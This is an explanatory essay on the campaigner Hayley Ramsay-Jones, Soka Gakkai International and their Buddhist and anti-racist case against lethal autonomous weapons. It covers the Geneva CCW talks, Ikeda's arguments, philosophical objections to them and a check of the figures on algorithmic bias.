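# Hayley Ramsay-Jones, Soka Gakkai International and religious opposition to autonomous weapons

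## Who is Hayley Ramsay-Jones, and how did a Buddhist organisation join the campaign against autonomous weapons?

Hayley Ramsay-Jones is a disarmament campaigner who has directed the Geneva office of Soka Gakkai International (SGI), the worldwide association of the Japanese lay Buddhist movement Soka Gakkai. In 2018 SGI joined Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations that started in April 2013 as the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. The coalition wants a treaty on weapons that pick and attack their own targets. Governments discuss such a treaty mainly in Geneva, under a UN convention whose rules let any member block a decision. Ramsay-Jones has been a speaker and adviser in connection with those talks, mostly on race and discrimination. SGI itself has drawn more on Buddhist ethics and the writings of its president, Daisaku Ikeda (1928–2023).

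### Autonomous weapons and the Geneva talks

An autonomous weapons system is a weapon that, once activated, selects targets and applies force to them without further human action. Campaigners call such weapons "killer robots", while the usual UN term is "lethal autonomous weapons systems", or LAWS. People build the weapon, decide what kinds of thing count as targets and switch it on, but they do not choose which person or object it strikes, or when. The operator of an ordinary remotely piloted drone chooses both.

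Definitions of autonomous weapons differ on borderline cases. SGI's *Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a statement of July 2026, covers weapons that select and strike targets "independent of human control or meaningful oversight". A ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles by itself while an officer watches, ready to stop it, fits the first definition but arguably falls outside SGI's. Governments had not settled on a definition either after eight years of talks. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2021 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2021), part of an archive kept by the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, shows that "characterisation" of the weapons was still on their agenda that year.

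The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1981 treaty on weapons that injure excessively or strike indiscriminately. It has 128 states parties. Its restrictions are in five protocols, each covering a kind of weapon, and supporters of new law on autonomous weapons have mostly hoped for a sixth. In 2013, the member states told their chair to convene an informal meeting of experts on the subject, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The discussions began in 2014, and a Group of Governmental Experts has led them since 2017, according to Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin's *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems*. The group is made up of national delegations rather than independent scientists, and is open to every member state.

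The group cannot make law. It works on a text, adopts a report and sends that report to the CCW's members, who meet every year and hold a larger Review Conference about every five years. Its mandate requires it to "conduct its work and adopt its report by consensus" (United Nations, 2022). Consensus here means that a text passes without a vote if no state objects, so one state can block a decision that the other 127 want. A state can also threaten to object in order to weaken a text, word by word, before it comes up for adoption. But the rule keeps the large military powers in the talks, since no majority can outvote them.

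Campaigners complained about this early on. By the end of 2018, 28 states wanted a ban, while Russia, the United States, Australia, Israel and South Korea rejected negotiations, and the members agreed only to continue discussions. In the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Report on Activities 2018* (2021), the coalition's coordinator, Mary Wareham, called consensus the convention's fundamental weakness.

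Eight years later the Seventh Review Conference went much the same way. On its opening day, 16 November 2026, Russia blocked the agenda in a dispute over the rights of observers, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). A clear majority then backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that by Thursday evening all the proposal's operative parts were in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark disputed words. At about two on Saturday morning the draft still had states "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone. Løvold, who favours a treaty, blames both Russia and the United States for weakening the text,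 though the last objections came from Russia. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that the 128 countries will keep talking until 2028.

Non-governmental organisations attend as observers, so they cannot vote or block decisions, but they can speak, usually after the states. On 29 August 2018, fourteen campaign groups and academic bodies spoke one after another at the end of a long debate on policy options. Their statements can be quite specific. In September 2026, Human Rights Watch (2026) urged the expert group to adopt the draft before it "in either its current form or a stronger one".

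They do much of their work outside the formal session, briefing diplomats at side events. During the April 2018 session the coalition held two, one on how to define the weapons and one on meaningful human control, the disputed standard that people must understand, direct and answer for each use of force. Organisations also sign joint texts, and SGI endorsed four at the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee on 11 October 2023, on subjects from youth education to protecting the environment in war (SGI, 2023).

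Campaigners' access depends on the states. According to Stop Killer Robots' *The story so far*, campaigners had to leave the room in November 2022 at Russia's insistence, after the formal meeting had ended without agreement. Russia made the same demand in May 2023, despite protests from many other delegations.

### SGI and its road from nuclear weapons to killer robots

Soka Gakkai belongs to the tradition of Nichiren, a thirteenth-century Japanese monk who put the Lotus Sutra at the centre of Buddhist practice. Lay people run it, and it says it has over 12 million members. SGI has held consultative status with the UN Economic and Social Council since 1983, which lets non-governmental organisations attend UN meetings, and it has offices in New York and Geneva. It has no mandate to speak for Theravada, Tibetan or Zen Buddhists, or for the other Nichiren schools, all of which have their own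 teachers and institutions.

SGI's disarmament work is older than its UN status. In September 1957 Josei Toda, the second president of Soka Gakkai, issued a declaration against nuclear weapons before 50,000 young people in Japan. Hirotsugu Terasaki, a senior SGI official, told Nuclear Abolition that the organisation's peace movement began with that declaration. Ikeda continued the theme in his annual peace proposals, policy essays addressed to governments and the UN from 1983 to 2022. SGI is also a member of the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons.

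SGI's *Peace Activities Annual Report 2024* puts nuclear and autonomous weapons under one heading, on the ground that both rest on "the radical negation of others". The comparison is moral, as the two have little in common in destructive power or in how an army would use them. Someone who thinks nuclear weapons are wrong because of the scale of the killing will not find it persuasive. SGI objects to the attitude towards the people the weapons are used against, so it can easily extend its campaign against nuclear weapons to autonomous ones.

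Soka Gakkai International (SGI) joined the campaign in 2018. SGI's *Stopping Killer Robots* cites growing concern about autonomy in weapons and about digital dehumanisation, which means reducing people to data used to make decisions that harm them. It also cites the principle that no one should delegate life-and-death decisions to machines. SGI wrote this explanation in retrospect, so it is better evidence of how the organisation now understands its membership than of why it joined.

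The timing fits the coalition's expansion. Stop Killer Robots grew from 68 member organisations in 29 countries in January 2017 to 100 in 54 countries at the end of 2018, and it credited much of the growth to small grants for national campaigns. SGI's published accounts of joining do not name the person who proposed it, so it is unknown whether SGI joined on Ramsay-Jones's initiative. She was active early, and the coalition's report on 2018 has a photograph of her as one of its campaigners, with her surname misspelt as "Ramsey-Jones".

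### Ramsay-Jones's public work

In Stop Killer Robots' *Real Stories*, a first-person profile, Ramsay-Jones says she directs SGI's Geneva office, which works mainly on human rights education, climate justice and disarmament. She calls its approach to disarmament "race-sensitive" and intersectional. Intersectionality is the idea that disadvantages such as those of race, sex and poverty combine and must be considered together. She says the office points out how weapons do the most harm to marginalised groups and how peace organisations can reproduce inequality.

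Her most formal appearance at the UN concerned nuclear weapons. On 25 April 2018, in Geneva, she read a joint statement at a preparatory meeting for the 2020 review of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. She spoke for Faith Communities Concerned about Nuclear Weapons, which had issued eight such statements since 2014. Twenty groups and individuals of Christian, Quaker, Muslim, Hindu and Buddhist affiliation had endorsed the 2018 statement, according to *Faith communities issue interfaith statement calling for urgent action toward nuclear abolition*, an SGI press release published by Religion News Service. The statement rejected any idea of security that sets the concerns of one nation above the good of humanity and the planet. It urged all states to join the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which had opened for signature less than a year earlier. Her colleague Kazuo Ishiwatari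 gave the chair a separate statement from SGI the same day.

Two years later, in 2020, Ramsay-Jones became a founding member of Stop Killer Robots' Working Group on Intersectionality. The campaign's steering committee invited her, Thompson Chengeta of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, and Wanda Muñoz of the Latin American network SEHLAC to found the group because of their earlier work on the subject. It first met officially in August. According to SGI's *Taking an Intersectional Approach to Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2020), its main task was to make the coalition more diverse and to advise the steering committee on inequality. In an Instagram interview that September, Ramsay-Jones argued that states and other powers have used weapons throughout history to uphold inequality. She added that campaigners must also ask where they perpetuate discrimination themselves.

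In May 2022 the coalition released *Immoral Code*, a 23-minute documentary about how far people are willing to let machines make life-and-death decisions. Viewers could sign a petition for new international law. Ramsay-Jones advised the filmmakers on representation, race and gender, and SGI supported the London launch with Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and others (SGI 2022). In the press release, she said that "AI is not neutral" and that racism enters at every stage from design to use. She makes this argument at length in a book chapter.

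The coalition followed the film with a campaign on digital dehumanisation, which opened on 7 December 2022 with six short videos. SGI's *Report on Disarmament Education Activities*, which covers June 2022 to May 2024, identifies the host of the series only as "a SGI representative". This was probably Ramsay-Jones, given her role in the coalition. SGI showed the series again in March 2023 at an event on women and technology during the UN's annual meeting on the status of women.

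Ramsay-Jones's current post is slightly uncertain. The May 2022 press release calls her director of the Geneva office. The annual report for 2024 says she campaigned in London that October, while a General Assembly committee was considering a resolution on autonomous weapons, but identifies her only as "of SGI".

Ramsay-Jones gives a more civic than religious explanation for her campaigning, and mentions neither Buddhist doctrine nor Ikeda. She writes that people hear so often that they have no say in how the world works that they come to believe it, and their apathy then keeps things as they are. She thinks acting early can still matter with autonomous weapons, because machines that decide who lives and who dies "haven't been normalised yet". She sees an older problem behind the technology, the habit of treating some groups as less worthy than others, and expects harmful uses of technology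 to keep appearing for as long as that habit lasts. She also writes that, as a dark-skinned person, she wonders whether an automatic soap dispenser or a face-recognition system will register her at all.

### What she said in Geneva

The available records do not show Ramsay-Jones presenting Ikeda's proposals to the Group of Governmental Experts, although she worked in Geneva and SGI promotes his ideas at the UN.

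Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2018 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2018) lists many non-governmental organisations among the speakers at that year's two sessions, in April and August, but not SGI. SGI is also missing from Reaching Critical Will's lists for 2019, 2020, and the September and December sessions of 2021. Religious organisations could speak under their own names, as the World Council of Churches did on 6 December 2021. Wareham and Kantack's *Report on Activities* (2020) describes the coalition's delegation to the CCW's annual meeting in November 2019 as more than two dozen people from thirteen organisations, and SGI was not one of them.

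These lists usually identify a coalition speaker only as "Ms." or "Mr.", so Ramsay-Jones could have delivered a statement for Stop Killer Robots without being named. They also do not cover the sessions after 2021. However, SGI publicises its UN work in some detail, and its accounts of 2022 to 2024 mention exhibitions, side events and a statement at a conference in Vienna, but no speech to the expert group.

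SGI records that Ramsay-Jones spoke by video at an interfaith side event on 27 August 2024, while the expert group was in session. She said that autonomous weapons work from data and pre-programmed algorithms, and that SGI was therefore "extremely concerned about algorithmic bias and discriminatory impact". She also drew on the Buddhist idea that all life is interconnected, concluding that "you cannot build true happiness on someone else's suffering". Her published remarks from that day do not cite Ikeda.

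Colleagues did cite Ikeda elsewhere. In Vienna in April 2024, at a workshop before an intergovernmental conference on autonomous weapons, Hayato Yamashita of SGI presented an idea from Ikeda's peace proposals about the distance between those who direct an attack and those who suffer it. Yamashita also delivered SGI's statement to the conference. On 23 July 2026, four months before the Review Conference, an SGI committee that builds on Ikeda's proposals issued a statement on autonomous weapons. World Tribune, SGI's American newspaper, published excerpts as *SGI Calls for Early Regulation of Autonomous Weapons* (2026).

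## Why does SGI say that a machine must never decide to kill?

SGI's argument starts from the dignity of life, its principle that every life has a worth that nothing can outweigh or replace. A machine has no sense of that worth, so SGI concludes that it should never decide to kill someone, even if it would choose the right person. Most of this reasoning comes from Ikeda, who worried about what these weapons do to the people who use them as well as to the people they kill.

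### Ikeda's warnings and the 2026 statement

Ikeda took up the subject in 2014, the year of the first informal CCW meeting on it, in a conversation with Kevin Clements, a peace scholar at the University of Otago in New Zealand. A Japanese monthly serialised their dialogue, which later appeared in English as *Toward A Century of Peace* (Ikeda and Clements, 2019). In the 2014 passage that SGI quotes, Ikeda warned that robotic weapons, once ordered to attack, go on killing without any human will intervening, and so without any possibility of conscience or remorse. He also said that they would not distinguish between civilians and combatants. Better sensors and software might one day solve that second problem, but they would not give a weapon a conscience, and Ikeda's later texts rely mostly on the argument about conscience.

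Five years later, in *2019 Peace Proposal*, Ikeda (2019) asked governments to promptly convene a conference to negotiate a treaty banning all lethal autonomous weapons. He wrote that no country had deployed them yet, but that the first deployment would change world security as much as nuclear weapons had. He expected states to use force more readily if they could fight without sending people. He acknowledged that older weapons, such as the V-1 flying bomb and the antipersonnel landmine, also worked without an operator. Drawing on the UN's 2018 disarmament agenda, he argued that artificial intelligence made the new weapons different because it could lead them to act in ways that nobody had foreseen or could explain.

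That April he gave an interview to a news agency, which IDN-InDepthNews published as *Eminent Buddhist Leader Urges Halt to Nuclear Weapons and Killer Robots* (2019). He pointed out that a CCW protocol had prohibited blinding lasers before anyone deployed them, in answer to people who thought it too hard to ban a weapon still in development.

Ikeda wrote much less about autonomous weapons in his next proposals. The disarmament pages of *2020 Peace Proposal* (Bharat Soka Gakkai, 2020) mention killer robots once, as a topic at a conference in Berlin. His concern in those pages was artificial intelligence in nuclear forces, and he wanted members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty to start work on prohibiting it. He repeated that call in *2022 peace proposal in full* (World Tribune, 2022), again without including autonomous weapons in his discussion of nuclear arms. *2021 Peace Proposal*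 (Ikeda, 2021) doesn't mention them in its discussion of nuclear disarmament either.

The SGI committee that issued the July 2026 statement drew on the texts of 2014 and 2019 but asked for a narrower ban. Ikeda had wanted to ban every lethal autonomous weapon. SGI now wants rules for autonomous weapons in general and, "above all", a ban on antipersonnel ones, which are designed to select and attack human beings. The International Committee of the Red Cross had proposed such a ban to the expert group in March.

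The narrower ban fits SGI's reasons in one way, since destroying an incoming missile violates no one's dignity. But a weapon that targets tanks also kills their crews, with nobody in a position to hold back, which is what Ikeda objected to. Because it targets vehicles, such a weapon could remain legal under SGI's 2026 proposal, subject to rules on human control.

### Two kinds of disconnect

Ikeda's main idea is a distinction between a physical and an ethical disconnect. The physical disconnect is the distance between an attack and the people who direct it, as in a drone strike. The ethical disconnect is the complete separation of the person who starts an attack from the fighting. A drone pilot may be a continent away but still watches the target and decides whether to fire, whereas someone who launches an autonomous weapon may never learn whom it targeted. Ikeda thought the ethical disconnect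 was in some ways more worrying than the military threat.

He explained it through two memories of Richard von Weizsäcker, the first president of reunified Germany, whom he had met in 1991. As a young infantryman in the Second World War, Weizsäcker was on a silent night march when his column sensed another silent column coming the other way and realised it was Russian. Both sides kept calm and felt their way past each other, and nobody was hurt. "We were supposed to kill each other," Weizsäcker wrote, "yet we would have preferred to embrace each other."

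The other memory is from 1973, when Weizsäcker visited Leningrad as a West German member of parliament. At a formal banquet he told his hosts that he had taken part in the siege of their city. The room fell silent, and then the mood gradually grew warmer. Ikeda had a similar experience a year later. He visited the Leningrad cemetery for the dead of the siege, and on his last day in the country he mentioned the visit to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin. Kosygin, who had been in the city during the siege, fell silent and then began to talk openly with him.

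The night march illustrates the argument that a person about to kill can recognise the other as someone like himself and stop. An autonomous weapon cannot recognise anyone in this way, and whoever launched it is no longer there to do so. Letting the weapon decide therefore removes the last chance of mercy.

Ikeda could have added the more practical reason that people can correct a machine's mistakes, which is useful even to a commander who has no interest in mercy. In 2020 he recalled that computers had several times reported incoming missiles during the Cold War when there were none, and that the people at the screens had trusted their own judgement and advised against striking back.

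Ikeda argued from the banquet that people who have killed in a war may later feel remorse, and that admitting it can help reconcile them with former enemies. If machines do the killing, nobody has quite the same remorse to admit, so making peace is harder for the two sides. He told IDN-InDepthNews that autonomous weapons could drastically limit the chances of reconciliation.

SGI has more recently argued that an autonomous weapon treats people as mere data and makes killing them trivial. The weapon compares what its sensors pick up with a description of a target, which can include a person's shape, heat or movements but not the worth of the person's life. SGI's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General*, on military uses of artificial intelligence, adds that armies automate in order to decide faster than their opponents, and that the faster they go, the less time anyone has to step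 in.

SGI's broadest objection is its comparison with nuclear weapons, which applies to owning autonomous weapons as well as using them. Ikeda said in 2014 that possessing either kind of weapon rested on a logic of annihilating supposed enemies. Soka Gakkai International's *Disarmament* describes the "negation of others" that SGI sees in both as a denial of other people's humanity and of their equal right to happiness and life. This description is easier to accept for a bomb meant for a city than for a weapon programmed to attack only soldiers.

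### A man at a checkpoint

Suppose a civilian walks up to a military checkpoint at dusk. A voice tells him to come forward, but he hesitates and reaches inside his coat for his papers.

A soldier a few metres away might shoot the man out of fear, or might see his face, wait another second and notice the papers. A drone pilot watching on a screen sees less and is in no danger, but can also wait or ask a colleague for a second opinion. Whichever of them fired would know that he had killed this man.

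If an autonomous gun guarded the checkpoint, it would shoot the man because he fit a profile that an officer had approved some hours earlier. The profile would treat anyone who came within a certain distance, ignored an instruction and made a certain movement as a threat. The designers could have built in a delay or a check for weapons, and the gun might then be less likely to shoot him than a frightened soldier would be. But it would still be following a rule that somebody wrote before he arrived, and nobody would have looked at him and decided to let him live.

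Ikeda's argument about holding back applies only to the autonomous gun, because a soldier who fires too soon has done something terrible but had the chance to stop. The argument about remorse also applies mainly to the gun, and only if the man dies. The objection to treating people as data applies more widely, since a drone pilot who fires at a suspicious pattern of movement also kills on the basis of data, and perhaps so does a soldier who works through a checklist. The objection to denying the man's humanity may apply more to a soldier who despises the local population than to the officer who approved a cautious profile.

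SGI's position is hardest to defend when an autonomous gun correctly holds its fire. A man goes home unharmed, yet SGI still has to say it was wrong for a machine to have the power to decide whether to kill him. Someone who judges weapons by how many people they kill will not see what was wrong with that.

### Soldiers, mines and mortars

Ikeda's own example shows that people often fail to hold back. The army that besieged Leningrad was made up of men capable of pity, yet the dead fill a memorial cemetery. Even on the night march, fear was part of the reason for restraint. Weizsäcker wrote that the men on both sides worried chiefly about their own survival, and a shot in the dark would have put everyone in danger. Ikeda's argument requires only that people sometimes hold back, which is true, but how many lives a ban would save depends on how often they do. Neither he nor SGI offers an estimate.

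Other weapons never hesitate either. A landmine kills whoever steps on it, possibly years after the war. SGI can easily accept that comparison, since most states have banned antipersonnel mines by treaty. Artillery is a more awkward comparison for SGI. In *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, the political philosopher Alex Leveringhaus (2022) imagines a gunner who fires a mortar shell towards enemy positions. The shell may kill one soldier rather than another, or nobody, and no one will ever know why it killed that one. He argues that an autonomous weapon that picks one enemy soldier out of several is no more of an insult to that soldier, because a person still decided to attack enemy soldiers and this one was in the wrong place.

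He also considers the reply that the gunner, unlike a machine, at least knows what a life is worth, but he doubts that this describes modern war. In the Kosovo conflict, NATO pilots flew at 15,000 feet, dropped their bombs on given coordinates and never saw the people below. If killing without thought for the victim's life violates dignity, then much ordinary warfare does too. Either all these ways of killing threaten dignity, which is an argument for pacifism, or none of them does.

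If nothing can outweigh the worth of a life, then killing by rifle would seem to be forbidden too. Yet SGI's 2026 statement accepts that protecting national security is an essential duty of every state. SGI therefore needs a reason beyond the dignity of life for holding that killing by machine is worse than killing by soldiers. The philosopher Dieter Birnbacher and the computer scientist Amanda Sharkey have also doubted that dignity is precise enough to single out autonomous weapons. Leveringhaus points out that people appeal to dignity on both sides of the debate about assisted suicide.

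The ethical disconnect is a better candidate for the missing reason, but it is a matter of degree. A mortar shell lands soon after the gunner fires, and little can change in between. An autonomous weapon might strike hours after launch, in a street that its operator has never seen and that has since filled with people. Ikeda's objection applies more strongly as the interval grows and the operator knows less. That is a good reason for strict limits on how long and where such a weapon may operate, but a weaker one for banning a weapon that works for thirty seconds in a place its operator can see.

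The remorse argument has a similar difficulty. The people who program the weapon and send it out can learn afterwards what it did. Leveringhaus thinks that saying nobody is responsible lets these people off too lightly, since they knew that the weapon might behave unexpectedly and used it anyway. Weizsäcker spoke as one of many who had taken part in the siege of Leningrad and had known how much the city was suffering, and he did not confess to a particular killing. An officer who had sent autonomous weapons into a city could say much the same thirty years later. People may feel less remorse for what they did not do with their own hands, but that is a psychological question on which Ikeda gives no evidence.

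### Would more precise weapons save lives?

Supporters of autonomous weapons argue that these weapons could obey the laws of war more strictly than soldiers do, and so kill fewer civilians. The United States, in papers to the CCW, and the American roboticist Ronald Arkin have both made arguments of this kind. John Williams argues in *Locating LAWS* (2021) that this way of thinking treats law and ethics as rules that a computer can apply, and emotion as something to keep out. Ikeda took almost the opposite view of emotion, as the thing that might stop a soldier from firing. Both views have some merit, because a soldier at a checkpoint can feel pity and panic at nearly the same time.

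In his 2019 interview, Ikeda said that the precision argument reminded him of the thinking behind "clean" and "smart" nuclear weapons, and that it was dangerous to suppose there were good and bad autonomous weapons. The comparison is a fair warning that a less destructive version can make a terrible weapon seem acceptable. But it assumes that autonomous weapons are terrible to begin with, which the other side disputes. A nuclear weapon with less fallout still destroys on an enormous scale, whereas a gun that hits fewer bystanders reduces the harm that people complained of.

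SGI gave a different answer in 2026. It asked whether states would still find these weapons acceptable if others also built them and used them on "one's own people". The idea goes back to a passage on human rights in Ikeda's 2015 peace proposal, where he wrote that nobody accepts violence against their own family, but people easily decide that others have brought it on themselves. It is a good question for a government that imagines itself only as the attacker.

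The question does not settle the matter, though, because people would not accept artillery fire on their own town either. It would be more useful to ask which kind of attack they would rather face if one were coming anyway. If shelling would kill ten civilians and an autonomous weapon would kill two, many of the townspeople would choose the autonomous weapon, and SGI does not say why they would be wrong. A government might also conclude from the original question that it should acquire such weapons first.

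SGI has a better reply in its claim that these weapons make it easier to go to war. If each attack kills half as many civilians but there are three times as many attacks, more civilians die. Leveringhaus doubts that anyone can show that a weapon causes more wars, since nobody can rerun history without it. But he thinks autonomous weapons would suit small, secret attacks that escape public scrutiny. He also mentions a hypothesis that precise weapons make armies reckless, because commanders trust them enough to use them in crowded cities. SGI could use both points to argue that autonomous weapons would not reduce deaths, but they are predictions, and a state could still overturn them with good evidence of fewer deaths.

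### The age of weapons

The most distinctly Buddhist part of the 2026 statement is a parable from the *Dirghagama*, a collection of early sutras. In SGI's retelling, a king abandons the old laws that put the people's well-being first, and society slowly decays. In the end people attack anyone they meet, as a hunter attacks a herd of deer, and human lives become very short. A few refuse to join in, saying, "If you do not harm me, I will not harm you." When the survivors later meet, they rejoice to find one another alive and welcome strangers like family. Compassion returns, and lives grow longer again.

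SGI reads the parable as showing that peace returned because people refused to kill, and argues that a vow not to harm others loses its meaning once machines do the fighting. The parable supports the idea that somebody has to be able to refuse. Its promise is also conditional, rather like a disarmament treaty in which each side gives something up provided that the others do.

But the story has no machines in it. Bad government drives human beings with all their faculties to hunt each other like deer. A reader could just as well conclude that the danger lies in rulers and hatred, whatever the weapon. A government that owns autonomous weapons can also keep a vow not to harm by leaving them switched off. The parable explains why Buddhists might care about restraint, but the case against autonomous weapons in particular needs a different argument.

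### A secular version, and a complaint about the West

Ikeda's argument about holding back does not depend on Buddhism. Leveringhaus defends a very similar argument on secular grounds and calls it the argument from human agency. Soldiers have often failed to engage the enemy even under orders, and he thinks this ability to refuse separates human agency from a machine's. Once an autonomous weapon is on its way, nobody can revise the decision to kill. He thinks pity and mercy can be good reasons not to kill someone even when the rules of war allow it, though he does not claim that an enemy soldier has a right to be spared.

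Leveringhaus claims less for the argument than Ikeda did. He thinks losing the chance of mercy is a real loss, but one that could be justified if the weapons saved enough lives, and that their defenders have to show that they would. SGI, by contrast, says a machine must never decide to kill. Leveringhaus's version is easier to defend, because someone who holds it can accept that the man at the checkpoint might be safer with the machine. It is also much less useful to a campaign for a ban, because the next generation of software could change the conclusion.

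Williams makes a more basic criticism of the whole debate on meaningful human control. He argues that both supporters and opponents of the weapons rely on a Western philosophical idea of the human being as a rational individual with rights. In Daoist, Confucian, Andean and some Indian traditions, a person's worth lies in relationships with others. Only one work in the literature he surveyed deliberately drew on a non-Western tradition, the southern African ethic of *ubuntu*, and it did so to support a legal right to dignity.

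SGI has partly done the same with Buddhism. Much of what it tells governments is about dignity, the right to life and humanitarian law, terms that diplomats already use. Ikeda's idea of an ethical disconnect is closer to what Williams has in mind, because it concerns the relationship between two enemies and describes a harm to both. It also lets SGI avoid some of Leveringhaus's objections, which are mostly about whether the dead soldier has been wronged.

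Williams also wants researchers to start with the people most likely to face these weapons, including those who have already lived under drones. SGI's 2026 statement mentions the attacks on civilians in Sudan, but it quotes only Weizsäcker on the experience of war.

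## How does Ramsay-Jones connect human dignity with racial bias?

Ramsay-Jones starts with the people most likely to face these weapons, as Williams thinks researchers should. She argues that software already misjudges people of colour, and that a weapon relying on similar software would kill them more often than others. She attributes both problems to the habit of dehumanising others. This connects her argument to SGI's principle of the dignity of life, but the two can lead to different conclusions, because SGI would still object to a weapon even if engineers could remove its bias.

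### "Intersectionality and Racism"

She makes the argument at length in "Intersectionality and Racism", a chapter published by Stop Killer Robots. Its latest citation is from January 2019. Intersectionality, the idea that disadvantages combine, comes from Black feminism. It is useful in testing software because average results for women and for Black people can both hide a much worse result for Black women.

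Ramsay-Jones first argues that software learns from an unequal society. She writes that white men develop most Western technology, so it works best for them. Old records also carry old prejudices into new systems. If police patrol a Black neighbourhood more heavily, they make more arrests there, the software counts the arrests as crime, and the police send more patrols. She cites California's gang database, which included 42 babies under a year old, 28 of whom had supposedly admitted to being gang members. Black people made up 78% of those in London's gang database and, according to police figures, 27% of those responsible for violent offences. That gap is suspicious, although gang membership is not the same as committing a violent offence.

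People cannot see how the software sorts them, and Ramsay-Jones says in her profile for Stop Killer Robots that they find it hard even to know when an algorithm has discriminated against them. A biased program can also harm more people than one prejudiced officer could, because it discriminates wherever police use it. In a weapon, the result would be unequal killing. Families of colour already struggle to hold anyone responsible when police or soldiers kill unlawfully, and she thinks they would struggle more if the programmer, the manufacturer and the commander could each blame someone else.

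Her evidence also counts against human beings. The police records are biased because officers were, so she has to show that a weapon would be worse than an armed officer. Her point about scale helps, but a correction to the software also reaches every copy, and engineers can test a program on thousands of cases before anyone uses it. Her point about accountability is stronger, because a bereaved family needs to know why a system killed their relative, and a statistical test showing that it treats one group worse wouldn't tell them.

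### Checking the figures

Three of the chapter's best-known figures need correcting. The first concerns COMPAS, software that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. The chapter says it gave African Americans risk scores 45% higher than those of comparable white offenders. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* reports instead that Black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a medium or high score, after adjustment for age, sex, criminal history and later reoffending. ProPublica also compared the software's errors for 7,214 people in a Florida county. Among those who did not reoffend within two years, the software had rated 45% of Black defendants as medium or high risk, against 23% of white defendants.

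Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high score meant much the same for both races, as *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018) recounts. Among defendants with a medium or high score, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants reoffended. Both sides had calculated correctly, and *The impossibility of "fairness"* (2017) traces the conflict to the difference in overall reoffending, which was 51% among Black defendants and 39% among white defendants.

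For example, suppose 50 out of 100 people in one group will reoffend, and 25 out of 100 in another. A score flags 60% of the reoffenders in each group, and 60% of the people it flags do reoffend. Among people who won't reoffend, it then wrongly flags 20 of 50 (40%) in the first group but only 10 of 75 (13%) in the second, although the score is equally reliable for both groups.

Ramsay-Jones's point about policing matters here because ProPublica counted a new arrest as reoffending. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, some of the difference between the groups comes from the police, which weakens Northpointe's defence. A weapons manufacturer could make the same kind of defence by showing that fighters made up the same share of the people its weapon killed in each of two ethnic groups, even while civilians in one group were three times as likely to be killed as civilians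 in the other.

The second figure, from research by Joy Buolamwini, is an error rate of 34.4% for dark-skinned women. The software was guessing whether a face was a man's or a woman's, though the chapter presents the errors as failures to recognise faces. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) describes the test correctly. The three commercial systems misclassified at most 0.8% of light-skinned men, but two of them misclassified more than 34% of darker-skinned women. Mistaking a woman for a man is a different error from mistaking her for a wanted person, but it could still be fatal if a weapon's target profile classified men as likely fighters.

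The third figure is the least accurate. The chapter says that the Metropolitan Police's face recognition misidentified more than 98% of the people at a Caribbean carnival in London. The 98% was the share of the system's matches that were wrong, as The Herald reported, not the share of the crowd that it misidentified. The cameras wrongly flagged 102 people at the events where the force used them, according to Liberties, a European civil liberties network. Tom's Hardware's *UK Police's Facial Recognition Systems Are Wrong Up To 98%* adds that they recognised two people correctly. That is a terrible record for a policing tool, but it does not show whether the errors mainly affected Black people.

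The Metropolitan Police's results are now far better. In 2024–25, 2,067 of its 2,077 live alerts were correct, according to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office. But eight of the ten people wrongly flagged were Black, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. The police said the imbalance was not statistically significant. Whether it was depends on who walked past the cameras. An unbiased system would produce eight or more Black people among ten errors about once in 18 times if half of those who walked past were Black, and almost never if a fifth were.

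The National Physical Laboratory (2025) tested the program that British police use to search stored photographs on their national database after a crime. In certain circumstances, the false positive rate was 0.04% for white people, 4% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Facial Recognition Bias Claims*. Among Black people, it was 0.4% for men and 9.9% for women. This test did measure face recognition, and it supports Ramsay-Jones's case for looking at race and sex together better than the figure she used. Police inspectors reported in November 2026 that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026).

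### From police software to weapons

The claim that bias found in police software would also appear in weapons is still mostly an inference. The Global Observatory reported that in 2021 some states at the Geneva talks opposed a reference to racial bias in a draft, partly because they wanted more research on whether artificial intelligence was biased at all. The British tests make that general doubt hard to sustain. It is more reasonable to doubt that the same bias would appear in a weapon, since many weapons would not scan faces.

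A weapon that searched for a named person by face would have much the same problem as the police software. One that detected heat and movement would not register skin colour, but it might classify a local way of gathering or carrying tools as hostile. In *Contemporary forms of racism, racial discrimination, xenophobia and related intolerance* (2024), Ashwini K.P., the UN's Special Rapporteur on racism, warns that even criteria such as weight and heat can reflect the biases of programmers and society. She adds that a government could deliberately choose a discriminatory target profile.

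She also explains how a system can discriminate even if its data represent everyone fairly. A bank that uses credit scores to measure risk will turn away more people from groups with low scores, whatever the designer intended. An army that treated phone contact with a known militant as a sign of belonging to the same armed group would put the militant's relatives and neighbours in danger.

The closest thing to a direct test concerns disability. Human Rights Watch describes a scholar who tested the kind of model an autonomous weapon could use. The model would have used force against a person travelling backwards in a wheelchair, because it predicted that wheelchairs would move forwards. More data only increased its confidence in the wrong prediction. One test cannot show how often this would happen in a war, but it is a reason not to assume that larger datasets will solve the problem.

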